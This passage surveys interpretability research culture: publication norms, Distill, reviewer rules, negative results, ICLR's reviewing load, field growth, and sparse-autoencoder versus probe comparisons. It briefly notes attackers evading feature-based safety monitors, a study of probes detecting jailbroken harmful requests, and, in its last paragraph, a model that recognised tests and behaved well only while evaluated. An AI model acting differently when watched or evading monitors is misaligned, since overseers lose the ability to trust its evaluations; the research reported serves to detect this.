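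Opinions differ on whether anyone should train on such signals. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a discussion of the company's plans, one commenter took no position on Goodfire but thought some ways of connecting interpretability to a model's rewards might be very helpful for safety. He compared this to compassion, which he thinks depends on an innate reward in the human brain. His argument supports studying the method carefully, but it leaves open how developers could preserve an independent test while using it.

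### Has it sped anything up?

There is some evidence that interpretability has influenced model design, but very little about how much time it has saved. Hobbhahn and Chan looked for three kinds of effect. First, trying to make a network easier to understand might make it more capable, but they knew of no case where it had. Second, interpretability tools might let developers test changes faster, and Hobbhahn and Chan thought this plausible. Third, a finding might inspire a new design. They knew of two recent papers that cited Anthropic's research on induction heads as a core motivation, and the papers' writers confirmed this.

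The two designs were H3 and Hyena, which built on H3. Neither appears to have changed how companies build their best models. If so, the research produced interesting papers without bringing more powerful AI much closer. But a single important discovery could matter more than dozens of minor ones, so we can't infer much about the next discovery from a few harmless examples.

Informal analysis may have had more effect. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts credits the sustained study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". Much of this work relied on intuition and rough experiments, but he argues that it still counts as interpretability. Under that broad definition, interpretability has already improved models, though it can be credited with much less if the term covers only reverse-engineering circuits.

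People who follow the field closely disagree about how much interpretability has advanced capabilities. In a discussion of *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy*, a post that argued interpretability could greatly boost capabilities, one commenter thought nobody had yet used it to make a "major counterfactual contribution to capabilities". Another replied that Olah's work had shaped how a huge number of people think about neural networks, and had probably led to many better decisions about how to build them. The first commenter doubted this and thought the most important intuitions came from elsewhere.

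Neither of them could settle this by counting citations, because we don't know what researchers would have done without Olah's work. Someone else might have had the same idea a month later. A company could learn more by giving interpretability tools to a random selection of its development teams and comparing how much compute and time the teams with and without them needed to reach the same result. Goodfire used interpretability in training to reduce one model's false statements, but we can't tell from that how much sooner a more powerful model will arrive. The effect so far looks small, and we can't quantify it.

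Some results would be hard to classify even with a good measurement. A model that makes up fewer facts is more trustworthy and more useful to its developer, so this improvement adds to both *B* and *H*.

### What to publish

Researchers who worry about speeding up AI capabilities can keep studying models but be more careful about who they share their findings with. Hobbhahn and Chan describe several levels of openness, some of which help a researcher's career more than others.

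| Where a finding goes | Who is likely to see it | Academic credit |
|---|---|---|
| A private draft | A small trusted circle, usually without newcomers | Little or none |
| A safety forum | Mostly people interested in AI safety, unless it goes viral | Usually none |
| A public preprint | Anyone in machine learning | Some; academics rarely recognise less |
| A leading conference | The widest and most mixed audience | The most |

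Hobbhahn and Chan recommend sharing a finding with a small trusted group first if it could greatly advance capabilities, and publishing it widely if it couldn't. They advise caution by default because nobody can take back a published idea. But they tell beginners not to worry much, since a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to produce anything dangerous.

Secrecy would seriously hinder the shift. Academics get credit for public work, so a researcher who shared an important explanation privately, which is the safest way, would get almost none. Interpretability may already face some hostility in universities, and Amodei was concerned by reports that a leading conference had rejected a popular workshop on it on what seemed to be a pretext. Secrecy would also shut out small groups that depend on other people's published tools, and fewer people would be able to find mistakes.

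Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, suggested a compromise in his contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's post. If he could coordinate everyone, he would create a large interpretability community whose members shared results freely with one another but not with outsiders, and promised not to use them to advance capabilities. Members could still check one another's work, but outside hiring committees couldn't read it, and any member who left for a company could take the ideas along.

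A narrower rule would hinder research less. A commenter on the same post thought researchers should withhold a result if they strongly suspected it would advance capabilities, as physicists once did with some findings relevant to nuclear weapons, but saw no reason for general caution about interpretability. Stephen Casper, another contributor, thought that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. He also pointed out that many methods for making networks easier to interpret worsen their performance, so those methods are safer to publish.

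Some findings carry risks other than speeding up capabilities. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, attackers who know which internal features a safety monitor tracks may be able to write inputs that don't activate them. The survey recommends that researchers who find a serious weakness in a deployed model work with the developer to fix it before publishing the details. It argues that dual use calls for care in releasing and applying results but does not justify restricting interpretability research itself. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists among its unanswered questions how to reduce the risks of the research and how to communicate results with the least chance of misuse.

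Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought publication rules mattered less than what the field admired. In his contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, he hoped for a large field that valued rigorous understanding, and said he would be sad if making models better were its most prestigious work. That hope makes it harder to win over machine-learning researchers, because the ones Olah interviewed in 2018 wanted interpretability to help them improve their models. Journals and conferences that reward explanations mainly for raising benchmark scores will attract more researchers, but they will also encourage the work most likely to speed up capabilities.

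## What has been tried to change what counts as a contribution?

Olah had tried to win academic credit for explanations before Hubinger wrote about his views. In March 2017, he and Shan Carter, then both at Google Brain, launched *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal whose articles combined text with interactive diagrams. Ideally, readers would be able to change a model and immediately see the effect. Nielsen (2017), a member of the journal's steering committee, announced that its articles would appear in Google Scholar and other standard indexes, which would help authors get credit.

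### A journal for explanations

The founders thought that explanations and visualisations could be valuable science but that institutions didn't see them as real publications. If a journal published them, authors could list them like any other paper, and more people would produce them.

Distill (2018) reported that in its first year the journal published 12 papers, drew over a million readers and averaged 23 citations per paper. That would have put it in the top 2% of journals in a major citation index, though the editors called the comparison somewhat unfair because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish mostly influential work. To count as a primary publication, *Distill* also had to follow the usual rule against publishing work twice, so it could only consider articles that differed substantially from anything formally published elsewhere. This made it harder to turn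 a conference paper into a *Distill* article.

In July 2021 the editors suspended the journal for a year and warned that the break might become indefinite. In their announcement, *Distill Hiatus* (2021), they explained why they had set out to publish such work and wrote that "we no longer believe this theory of impact". They had found that open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and that publication in a journal didn't sway conservative ones. They had also come to think that authors were held back less by the lack of a venue than by the great effort the articles took and the need for both scientific and design skills, which few people had.

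The editors, all volunteers with other jobs, had supplied much of that effort themselves. They spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, improving the diagrams and the writing, and several of them burned out. Their duties also conflicted, because an editor who had spent weeks helping an author then had to decide whether to reject the article. Some authors offered their editors co-authorship, which the editors' work often deserved, but an editor who accepted could no longer judge the article independently. Critics complained that *Distill* published too many articles by its own editors, so the editors held back several of their own that they thought readers would value.

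The editors' view of how institutions behave is an impression, not backed by figures on hiring or promotion. But they had founded the journal on the opposite belief and worked on it for years, so they probably didn't give up that belief lightly.

*Distill* tested an unusually demanding format as well as the idea of giving credit for explanations. An author had to understand something new, explain it clearly and build interactive graphics. Most interpretability papers don't need interactive graphics, and ACL accepted hundreds of interpretability papers in 2023 as ordinary conference papers. *Distill* also published only 12 papers in its first year, too few to change what most hiring committees expected. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that explanations can't earn credit. It is fairly good evidence that a prestigious label isn't enough when the work takes much longer, since an article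 that earns the same credit as a conference paper then earns less per hour.

The editors recommended that most authors publish such articles on their own websites. ICLR now has a track for blog posts, which offers an option between self-publishing and a full paper. According to ICLR's fact sheet, the 2026 conference included 58 posters from this track, about one for every 92 accepted papers.

### Telling reviewers not to demand a record

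Changing a conference's instructions to reviewers takes much less work than running a journal. In its *Guidance for Reviewers* for 2019, ICLR asked reviewers to give consideration to papers with state-of-the-art results on well-studied problems, and warned that reviewers often penalised papers on less explored topics too heavily. For 2020, ICLR gave reviewers three general questions to answer and mentioned neither point.

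ICLR's current rule appeared in the guide for its 2021 conference, issued in 2020. In answer to a frequently asked question, the organisers wrote that falling short of the best existing score was not "by itself" a reason to reject a submission. A paper could be valuable by convincingly demonstrating new, relevant and important knowledge. ICLR kept the rule among the frequently asked questions for 2022 and added "insightful" to the kinds of knowledge that count. By 2026, it had also included the rule in the four questions that every reviewer should answer, under significance.

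Other conferences made similar changes around the same time. CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, gave reviewers almost the same rule in its 2020 *Reviewer Guidelines*. ACL's 2021 *Reviewing Advice* told reviewers not to accept papers just for better results, or reject them for failing to beat the best results. That year AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, preferred solid papers that explored new territory to those that advanced the state of the art only incrementally. But NeurIPS still asked whether a submission advanced the state of the art "in a demonstrable way". This was one of several questions about significance, and a paper could also qualify by offering unique data or conclusions.

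The words "by itself" allow a reviewer who is disappointed by a score to add a complaint about novelty and reject the paper for both reasons. ICLR's own examples may also have sent a mixed message. In 2021 and 2022 the organisers reprinted a rejection from an earlier year as an example of a good review, and one of its complaints was that the method was only marginally better than its competitors. The complaint was reasonable given the paper's claim that its method was superior, and the reviewer was more worried about missing comparisons. But an inexperienced reviewer could easily learn from it that a narrow margin counts against a paper.

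It is hard to tell whether the rule has changed any decisions. Kargaran and colleagues found that complaints about results mattered little in ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025, but they had no reviews from before 2021 for comparison. Someone could use ICLR's archive to compare how often reviewers objected to the lack of a record in 2020 and in 2021. Paper Copilot, a website that tracks conference statistics, gives 2,594 submissions for the first year and 3,014 for the second, so the conference hadn't changed drastically in size. But CVPR's rule was already in force, and people who review for one conference often review for others, so a fall in such objections might reflect a wider change of opinion. In 2023, authors at ACL still complained of reviewers using the shortcut, which suggests that organisers can't remove it just by forbidding it.

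### Workshops, journals and checklists

Researchers have also created places for work that ordinary conferences tend to overlook. A workshop at NeurIPS in 2019 invited retrospectives, in which researchers describe what they have learned since publishing their own papers, what they left out and which sensible ideas failed. *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2020) summarises the discussions there. Researchers can be more candid in a retrospective than in the original paper because reviewers have already accepted the paper. But few formal venues published retrospectives, so researchers got little credit for writing them.

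The participants also saw problems with their own proposals. A regular workshop might create a second tier of publication, and authors forced to write retrospectives might do the bare minimum. Junior researchers could damage their careers by admitting mistakes, so some participants wanted senior researchers, or the winners of best-paper awards, to go first. Others suggested prizes for the best discussion of a paper's limitations. The participants also thought machine learning should have something like the track at a leading computer-security conference that accepts critical reviews of existing research, even if the reviews contain no new results.

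Workshops tend to give authors an audience but little formal credit. Under ICLR's rules for its 2027 conference, a workshop paper doesn't count as a previous publication, so its authors can still submit the work to the main conference. But a workshop paper also doesn't qualify them to review for ICLR, while a paper in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) does, on the same terms as a NeurIPS paper.

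At the 2019 workshop, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed giving journals a larger role. Researchers would post their papers online and submit them to journals, and conferences would choose from what the journals had accepted. Conferences would then publicise good work instead of filtering it, and authors would no longer have to rush to meet deadlines. ICLR does this on a small scale, and its 2026 meeting included 58 posters on papers from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

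ICML has also published position papers, which argue for a view and don't have to present a new method or record. Both proposals described below appeared in its proceedings as position papers. A researcher can therefore publish at a leading conference by arguing that explanations deserve more credit, but this doesn't help someone whose paper offers an explanation.

Conferences have tried to improve ordinary papers with checklists that ask authors whether they have reported details such as their settings and code. These rules are mild. NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection, and that authors should generally be rewarded for being candid. ICLR encourages authors to submit code and a paragraph on reproducibility but requires neither, and its reviewers don't have to look at the code.

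Authors may already have a reason to release code, since Jung and colleagues found that ICLR accepted papers with supplementary material more often. We can't learn what a checklist adds from that correlation. We would need to see code release rise faster at conferences that adopt a checklist than at similar ones that don't. Whether or not checklists increase code release, they mainly make benchmark results easier to trust. They also help people study a method, but they don't give anyone credit for explaining it.

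### Publishing what didn't work

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, want reviewers to accept some papers on methods that fail to beat existing ones. They acknowledge that reviewers have rejected their own papers for uncompetitive results, but say the proposal isn't a vendetta. They call a result negative when an experiment gives no good reason to think a method predicts better than its rivals on a relevant set of problems. The method may be new, or an established one that does worse than people expected.

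They argue that predictive performance is a poor measure of a paper's worth. In one of their examples, Roberts and colleagues reviewed machine-learning models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course. They found 2,212 studies, closely examined the 62 most promising and concluded that none of the models was clinically useful.

Karl and colleagues' other main argument is that publishing only successes wastes effort, because researchers unknowingly repeat each other's failures. They compare the field to a reinforcement-learning program that receives rewards but never penalties. Some negative results about existing methods have also led to better ones. In 1994 Bengio and colleagues described how the training signal in recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, fades as it passes back through many steps. Three years later, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed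 the LSTM to overcome this weakness.

Karl and colleagues consider the objection that a failure teaches readers less than a success, because it may come from a bug or bad tuning. They reply that a success can also come from lucky settings or a convenient choice of datasets, so reviewers should demand careful experiments in both cases. This is true, but the two kinds of result still aren't equally informative. Suppose one new idea in ten works, and a careless experiment fails for half of the ideas that work and 95% of those that don't. After a failure, the chance that the idea works is

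P(works | failed) = P(works) × P(failed | works) / P(failed) = (0.1 × 0.5) / 0.905 ≈ 5.5%

The failure lowers the chance that the idea works only from 10% to 5.5%, while a success in the same experiment would have raised it to about 53%. If a more careful experiment fails for only a tenth of the ideas that work, a failure lowers the chance to about 1.2%, which gives readers good reason to try something else. These figures are invented, but they support Karl and colleagues' emphasis on careful design, usable code and a thorough analysis of why a method failed. With such an analysis, a negative result also contributes to understanding.

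The other objections are that negative results would lower the average quality of papers and that new biases would replace the old one, since reviewers might prefer failures on fashionable topics, for example. Karl and colleagues accept that a paper with a performance gain will usually be more influential, and they don't want negative results to fill most of the programme. They mostly rely on careful reviewing to prevent these problems. But much of their case rests on reviewers using performance as a shortcut, so it is optimistic to expect the same reviewers to assess failures well.

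Their most ambitious suggestion would make the shortcut harder to use. Authors would first submit only their idea and experimental design, and reviewers would make an initial decision before seeing any results. They would check the full paper later. However, authors who already knew their results could still decide not to submit the failures. This process would also suit some interpretability research badly, because a researcher exploring a trained model often can't say in advance what she will look for.

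Less ambitious measures would take almost no effort. For example, challenge winners could describe what they tried before finding their solution. A 2022 contest on counting animals in camera-trap images encouraged its participants to do this. Winners can admit their failures safely because they have already won.

Attempts so far haven't been very encouraging. NeurIPS has hosted a workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, and language researchers have held a workshop on negative results. But Karl and colleagues report that an online journal for negative results had seen little activity in recent years, and that nobody followed up a 2011 special issue on unexpected findings. They also report that preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before running an experiment, hasn't caught on in machine learning.

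Competition may explain some of this. Karl and colleagues cite a model by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which researchers gain from publishing failures only if competition isn't too fierce. When several groups are racing to the same goal, a group that reveals a dead end saves its rivals time.

### Judging an idea by what it predicts

Diaz-Rodriguez's Ideas First proposal would reward papers for testing explanations. A paper would start with an idea about how a model works, often developed in a simplified setting. It would then state the idea's signature, a pattern that should appear in a realistic model if the idea is right. Finally, the researcher would design an experiment to look for that pattern, including in cases where it should be absent.

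One of Diaz-Rodriguez's examples is about a simple classifier that separates two groups of points with a straight line. Many lines may separate them perfectly, but they can differ in their margin, which is the distance from the line to the nearest point. Theorists proved that, with some common measures of error, ordinary training moves the line towards the widest possible margin, even though a wide margin isn't an explicit goal of the training.

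We can see why from the loss. Late in training, a correctly classified point at a distance γ from the line adds roughly

e^(−γ*s*)

to the loss, where *s* is the overall size of the weights, which keeps growing. Compare a point at a distance of 1 with another at a distance of 2. When *s* is 1, the nearer point adds about 2.7 times as much to the loss. When *s* is 10, it adds about 22,000 times as much. Almost all the remaining loss then comes from the nearest points, so training moves the line away from them.

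If real networks behave similarly, the margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, should keep growing after a network has classified every training example correctly. Lyu and Li tracked the margin in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR and saw this growth. A flat or shrinking margin would have counted against the idea. They could run this test on small, standard datasets, and the result would have been informative whether or not the networks set a record.

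Diaz-Rodriguez's approach is a good answer to the worry that explanations are too vague to judge. His three examples, though, are well-known successes that researchers had published under the existing rules. They show that such work can succeed, but they don't show how much of it reviewers currently reject.

Another example, which he invented to illustrate the whole procedure, shows how much skill reviewers would need. The idea is that attention makes a language model stick more closely to the topic of its prompt as the prompt gets longer. The signature is that the model's continuation becomes more similar to the prompt. In the imagined results, three open-weight transformers show this rise for prompts of 10 to 200 tokens, but a simple recurrent network, which has no attention, doesn't.

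Diaz-Rodriguez imagines a reviewer asking for longer prompts, newer models and a benchmark score, and argues that these would add cost without improving the test. He is probably right about the benchmark score, but a better reviewer might object that a longer prompt gives any competent model more information about the topic, with or without attention. The recurrent network might lack the pattern just because it writes worse text. A capable model without attention, such as a state space model, would be a more convincing control.

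He discusses the related objection that researchers can unconsciously tune a targeted experiment until it confirms the story they prefer, whereas a shared benchmark is harder to manipulate. He replies that explicit predictions and negative controls can make targeted tests at least as rigorous. This holds if researchers state the prediction before running the experiment and choose demanding controls, but reviewers usually see only the finished paper, so they can't easily tell whether the prediction came first.

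Others would object that he mixes up evidence and fairness. They might say that if research on leading models needs enormous compute, governments should fund poorer groups, and standards of evidence should stay the same. Diaz-Rodriguez thinks the two can't be separated, because standards that exclude many researchers also exclude their ideas. He also criticises extensive reproducibility checks because they disadvantage researchers in poorer countries and at teaching-focused institutions. His case is strongest when a larger experiment wouldn't change the conclusion, and weaker for checks such as repeated runs, since the best-of-20 problem affects small laboratories too.

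### Can reviewers take on more work?

All these reforms call for more careful reviewing, and reviewers are already overloaded. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference, about two-thirds more than the 11,672 that Paper Copilot lists for 2025. The 2026 total was more than six times the number in 2021, when the rule about state-of-the-art results appeared.

For 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about 4.2 each. If checking an explanation properly added one hour to every review, it would add about 76,000 hours in total, or about 42 years of full-time work for one person. The organisers accepted 5,355 papers, 27.4% of all submissions and about 39% of those that weren't withdrawn or rejected without full review.

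AI has added to the work of peer review. The organisers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews appeared to be written entirely by a language model. They also rejected papers that cited nonexistent publications, after at least three people had checked each suspicious case. Separately, someone exploited a security flaw to publish the names of many authors and reviewers during the discussion period. After reports of threats and collusion, the organisers restored the scores from before the discussion and assigned new area chairs, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended.

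ICLR already punishes some bad reviewing. In 2026, late reviewers couldn't see the reviews of their own papers until they had finished reviewing, and those who ignored warnings about poor reviews risked having their own papers rejected. These penalties can discourage empty reviews, but they are less likely to catch someone who writes a long, tidy review without thinking about whether the paper's explanation is right.

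For 2027, ICLR's organisers decided to limit submissions. Nobody may be an author on more than 20 papers. Researchers who have never published in a major conference or journal in the field may submit only one paper unless a co-author has. If authors exceed either limit, ICLR will reject the excess papers at random. Anyone with three or more papers must also review at least six.

According to ICLR's explanation of the policy, about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author qualified to review. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than 20 papers, so the higher limit will directly affect very few people.

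The one-paper limit may not reduce the load much either. About 40% of the papers without a qualified author, or about 8% of all submissions, came from people who had submitted several such papers. The limit would have removed fewer than that in 2026, even if nobody had found a way round it, because each author could have kept one. The organisers expected many more such papers for 2027, so the limit may matter more that year. The limit also gives experienced researchers a reason to sell or trade their names as co-authors, a risk the organisers acknowledge. ICLR plans to announce its decisions in December 2026 and to share data on how the policies worked.

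The limit could hinder the shift Olah wanted. He hoped to attract neuroscientists and systems biologists, and a group of them without a machine-learning publication could submit only one paper. The organisers accept that the policy may hold back established researchers from other fields. But such a group might want to submit only one careful paper, which would be more likely to get a thorough review if others submitted fewer papers.

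The organisers distinguish between a paper's correctness, which they consider mostly objective but often very laborious to check, and its significance, which they call "entirely subjective". If they are right, telling reviewers to value explanations can change how they judge significance, but they will have no more time to check the claims. This matters more now that AI can produce something that looks like an explanation with little effort. The organisers cite a post in which the chairs of COLM, a conference on language models, call poor AI-generated papers on theory and interpretability "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability". A conference that gave more credit to explanations without checking them properly would probably receive many more such papers.

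## Has the field begun to move?

Starting in 2020, CVPR, ICLR and ACL told reviewers not to reject a paper merely because it didn't set a record. If researchers then moved away from chasing records, the papers accepted at these conferences should reflect that. Besides finding that about half of the leads near the top of leaderboards were fragile, Oh counted how many accepted papers mention the state of the art in their abstracts.

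| Conference | Share in 2021 | Share in 2025 | Papers in 2021 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 53.3% | 41.2% | 885 | 1,184 |
| AAAI | 36.8% | 36.4% | 609 | 1,158 |
| ACL | 32.7% | 19.7% | 232 | 335 |
| ICLR | 28.6% | 24.4% | 246 | 903 |
| NeurIPS | 25.0% | 27.7% | 627 | 1,611 |
| ICML | 22.3% | 23.4% | 264 | 783 |

The number of these papers rose at all six conferences because each accepted many more papers. The total more than doubled, from 2,863 to 5,974, while the share fell from 33.4% to 29.0%. About a third of that fall occurred because ICLR and ICML, where the phrase is less common than average, grew fastest. If every conference had kept its 2021 weight in the total, the share would have fallen only to 30.4%.

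The share fell clearly at the three conferences that had changed their instructions, and rose at NeurIPS, which in 2021 still asked reviewers whether a submission advanced the state of the art. We would expect this pattern if the instructions worked, but the timing doesn't fit that explanation well. ICLR's share was still 30.2% in 2023, two years after its rule appeared. ACL's biggest drop, from 27.8% to 20.5%, came between 2023 and 2024, when large language models were becoming the conference's main subject. A researcher who tests a company's model can't easily claim to have built the best one, so the new models may explain ACL's fall better than the new instructions.

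The phrase is also a rough measure of SOTA-chasing. It may appear in an abstract that claims no record, such as one for an interpretability paper that examines a state-of-the-art model. Other authors claim "the best performance" without using the phrase, so Oh warns that his count may be too low. A paper that claims no record may also present a dataset or an application instead of an explanation.

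### How much interpretability has grown

To find out whether explanations are replacing records, we need to count both. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five of these conferences (all but AAAI). They found that mechanistic interpretability has grown quickly from almost nothing.

| Year | Accepted papers | On mechanistic interpretability | Share |
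|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12,121 | 13 | 0.11% |
| 2024 | 14,399 | 27 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 100 | 0.51% |

The count rose nearly eightfold in two years and the share nearly fivefold. The count for the broader keyword "interpretability" grew to 4.4 times its 2022 level, while the conferences grew to 2.3 times their size, so its share about doubled. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports a smaller-scale rise from a search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, with three publications on mechanistic interpretability in 2022, nine in 2023 and 23 in 2024.

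Some of this growth may come from authors adopting a fashionable name for work they already did. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the papers instead of relying on keywords. They found 617 papers on explainability, a broader field that includes interpretability, at two recent meetings each of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Their percentages imply about 20 mechanistic papers at NeurIPS in 2023 alone, more than Khanbayov and Kurban found at five conferences that year.

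Between the earlier and the later meeting of each conference, the number of mechanistic papers rose from about 41 to 92, or from 0.6% to 0.9% of all accepted papers. Explainability papers of every kind rose from about 244 to 370, but their share rose only from 3.3% to 3.6%. Mechanistic papers account for nearly all of that rise in share. Papers on other ways of explaining models rose from about 203 to 278, about as fast as the conferences grew.

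ICLR's figures also show that a decline in papers on benchmark records needn't mean a comparable rise in papers on understanding models. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of its abstracts that mention the state of the art fell by 3.5 percentage points, while the share of its papers on explainability rose by about 0.3 points. In 2025 ICLR accepted 903 papers that mention the state of the art and about 163 on explainability, about 49 of them mechanistic.

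Moshkovitz and colleagues found 79 explainability papers among 2,871 at CVPR in 2025, and only about six were mechanistic. Olah found his early circuits in an image-recognition network, but researchers at CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, have hardly taken up his approach. At ACL, Moshkovitz and colleagues found 108 explainability papers among 1,978, or 5.5%. Two years earlier, a quarter of ACL submissions had listed interpretability as a contribution, but authors could list several contributions, and many more researchers do some analysis of a model than write papers mainly about explaining one.

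The field can change direction quickly, as it did with language models, but interpretability has seen no similar growth. At the five conferences Khanbayov and Kurban studied, fewer than 340 papers (less than 4%) had "language model" among their keywords in 2022. In 2025, 3,720 papers did (nearly 19%).

Khanbayov and Kurban expect mechanistic interpretability to reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. They base this partly on a rule that picks out topics likely to surge, using signs such as fast recent growth at several conferences. When they tested the rule on 2022 data, it picked out 71 topics, and 19 of these (27%) at least tripled by 2025. That is twice the rate for all topics, but the rule was still wrong about the other 52.

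We don't have comparable figures for workshop submissions, company teams or public funding. Neel Nanda told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that the field had grown from a handful of people to a couple of hundred in about five years. He thought it was probably too popular compared with other safety research, and attributed its popularity to the romance of understanding an alien mind, good teaching materials, and the small amount of compute a beginner needs. Two of these reasons are close to the attractions Olah listed in 2019, so Olah's forecast about recruits has held up fairly well. The recruits are still few compared with the tens of thousands of people who submit papers to ICLR.

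### Mostly new methods

Many explainability papers resemble other machine-learning papers. According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, 77% present a new method as their main contribution, and 74% compare methods with existing ones. Only 11% formally define what they mean by an explanation, and 11% test explanations on people. Olah had hoped researchers would study what existing models do, but a typical paper in this sample offers a new tool for studying them.

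The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers about the papers by hand and agreed with 22, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. Errors of that size could move the 77% figure by several points, but they are unlikely to bring it below half.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. About 53% had chosen one because it was easy to implement, 47% because it was popular, and 29% because it had rigorous research behind it. About three-quarters said the method had helped at least moderately, but 44% said they had struggled to check whether an explanation was good. People who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues also aim their critique mainly at methods that promise to help users, and exempt work whose goal is scientific understanding of what happens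 inside a model.

### A score for explanations

Interpretability researchers have also competed on scores, most clearly with sparse autoencoders, the networks that split a layer's activity into features. Training one roughly means minimising

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where *h* is the layer's real activity, *ĥ* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and λ sets the price of using another feature. A better autoencoder reconstructs the activity more accurately with the same number of features. Researchers could measure this easily, so they proposed new designs and compared them on it.

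But a better score can come with a worse explanation. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for words that start with E and another for "elephant". When the model reads "elephant", both should be active, for a total penalty of 2λ. The autoencoder can reduce the penalty by λ if it stores the first-letter information in the elephant feature and switches the other one off. The other feature then represents words that start with E except "elephant", which Nanda gives as an example of the nonsensical concepts these networks produce. Researchers call this feature absorption, and newer designs have reduced it.

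Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) admit to "significant tactical errors" in that work. They had found designs with less error, but didn't know how much error was acceptable or what the improvement made possible. They now think they would have progressed much faster by testing autoencoders on practical tasks. They had wanted to understand models but spent months improving a number without learning much from it, which is the habit Olah had hoped interpretability would replace.

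Other groups have built benchmarks that test usefulness more directly. SAEBench combines several tests of sparse autoencoders, including one on removing knowledge from a model. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods for locating mechanisms. AxBench tests ways of steering a language model, which means changing its behaviour by altering its internal activity. Wu and colleagues, who built AxBench, report as their main result that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders.

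This is a good use of a benchmark. Sparse autoencoders were popular and produced attractive examples, so without a comparison researchers might have kept assuming they were the best tool for steering.

### When simple probes did better

In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind (2025) ran a similar comparison on a safety problem. They tried to detect harmful requests, even when users disguised them with a jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's safeguards). They used a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

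The simplest detector was a linear probe. It takes the numbers *h* in one layer, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up, and it calls a request harmful when

*w* · *h* + *b* > 0

The researchers learned *w* and *b* from labelled examples. They compared this probe, which can use every number in the layer, with probes limited to one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They expected the limited probes to work better on new kinds of request, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features is less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

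They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks the probes hadn't seen. Some test prompts only looked harmful, for example because they asked the model to repeat a harmful request in capital letters. The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new data. A probe with one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features fit them and did well on similar data, but it was clearly worse on the new kinds of request. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

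One further test suggested a reason. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the layer's real activity, the probe also did worse on the new data. The autoencoder seems to have thrown away information that the probe needed.

The autoencoder did help in one way, by showing the researchers that harmful and harmless prompts differed in accidental formatting details, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers then removed these differences. Smith and colleagues point out that this made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoder, since the ordinary probe might otherwise have learned the accidental patterns. But they thought they could plausibly have found the problem without the autoencoder.

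The experiment also tested how well each method finds a concept that researchers can already name and label. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so it may be more useful for discovering something nobody thought to look for, and Nanda still recommends it for that. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that one task can't rule out every other use.

But other tests had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. They also found that simple methods could match the autoencoders' apparent success at identifying bad data. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and Smith and colleagues' study, so the two aren't independent, but Wu and colleagues' result on steering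 came from another group. Smith and colleagues reduced their work on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had put too much effort into them.

ICML published Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, even though its main finding was that a fashionable method hadn't helped. But Smith and colleagues posted their results informally because they didn't think the results were a good fit for a paper. A company team can give up a publication more easily than a doctoral student can.

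### The pragmatic turn

By the end of 2025, DeepMind's team had changed its goal as well as its tools. It had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks almost in full to what Nanda, Engels and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability. A project now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI. The researchers choose a proxy task, which is a measurable test of progress on that problem, and try the simplest methods first. The task might be to find a goal that someone has deliberately hidden in a model, or to predict which change to a prompt will stop bad behaviour.

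Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When interpretability researchers subtracted a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to this awareness, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The researchers could show that the 0% result was misleading without a full account of how the model worked.

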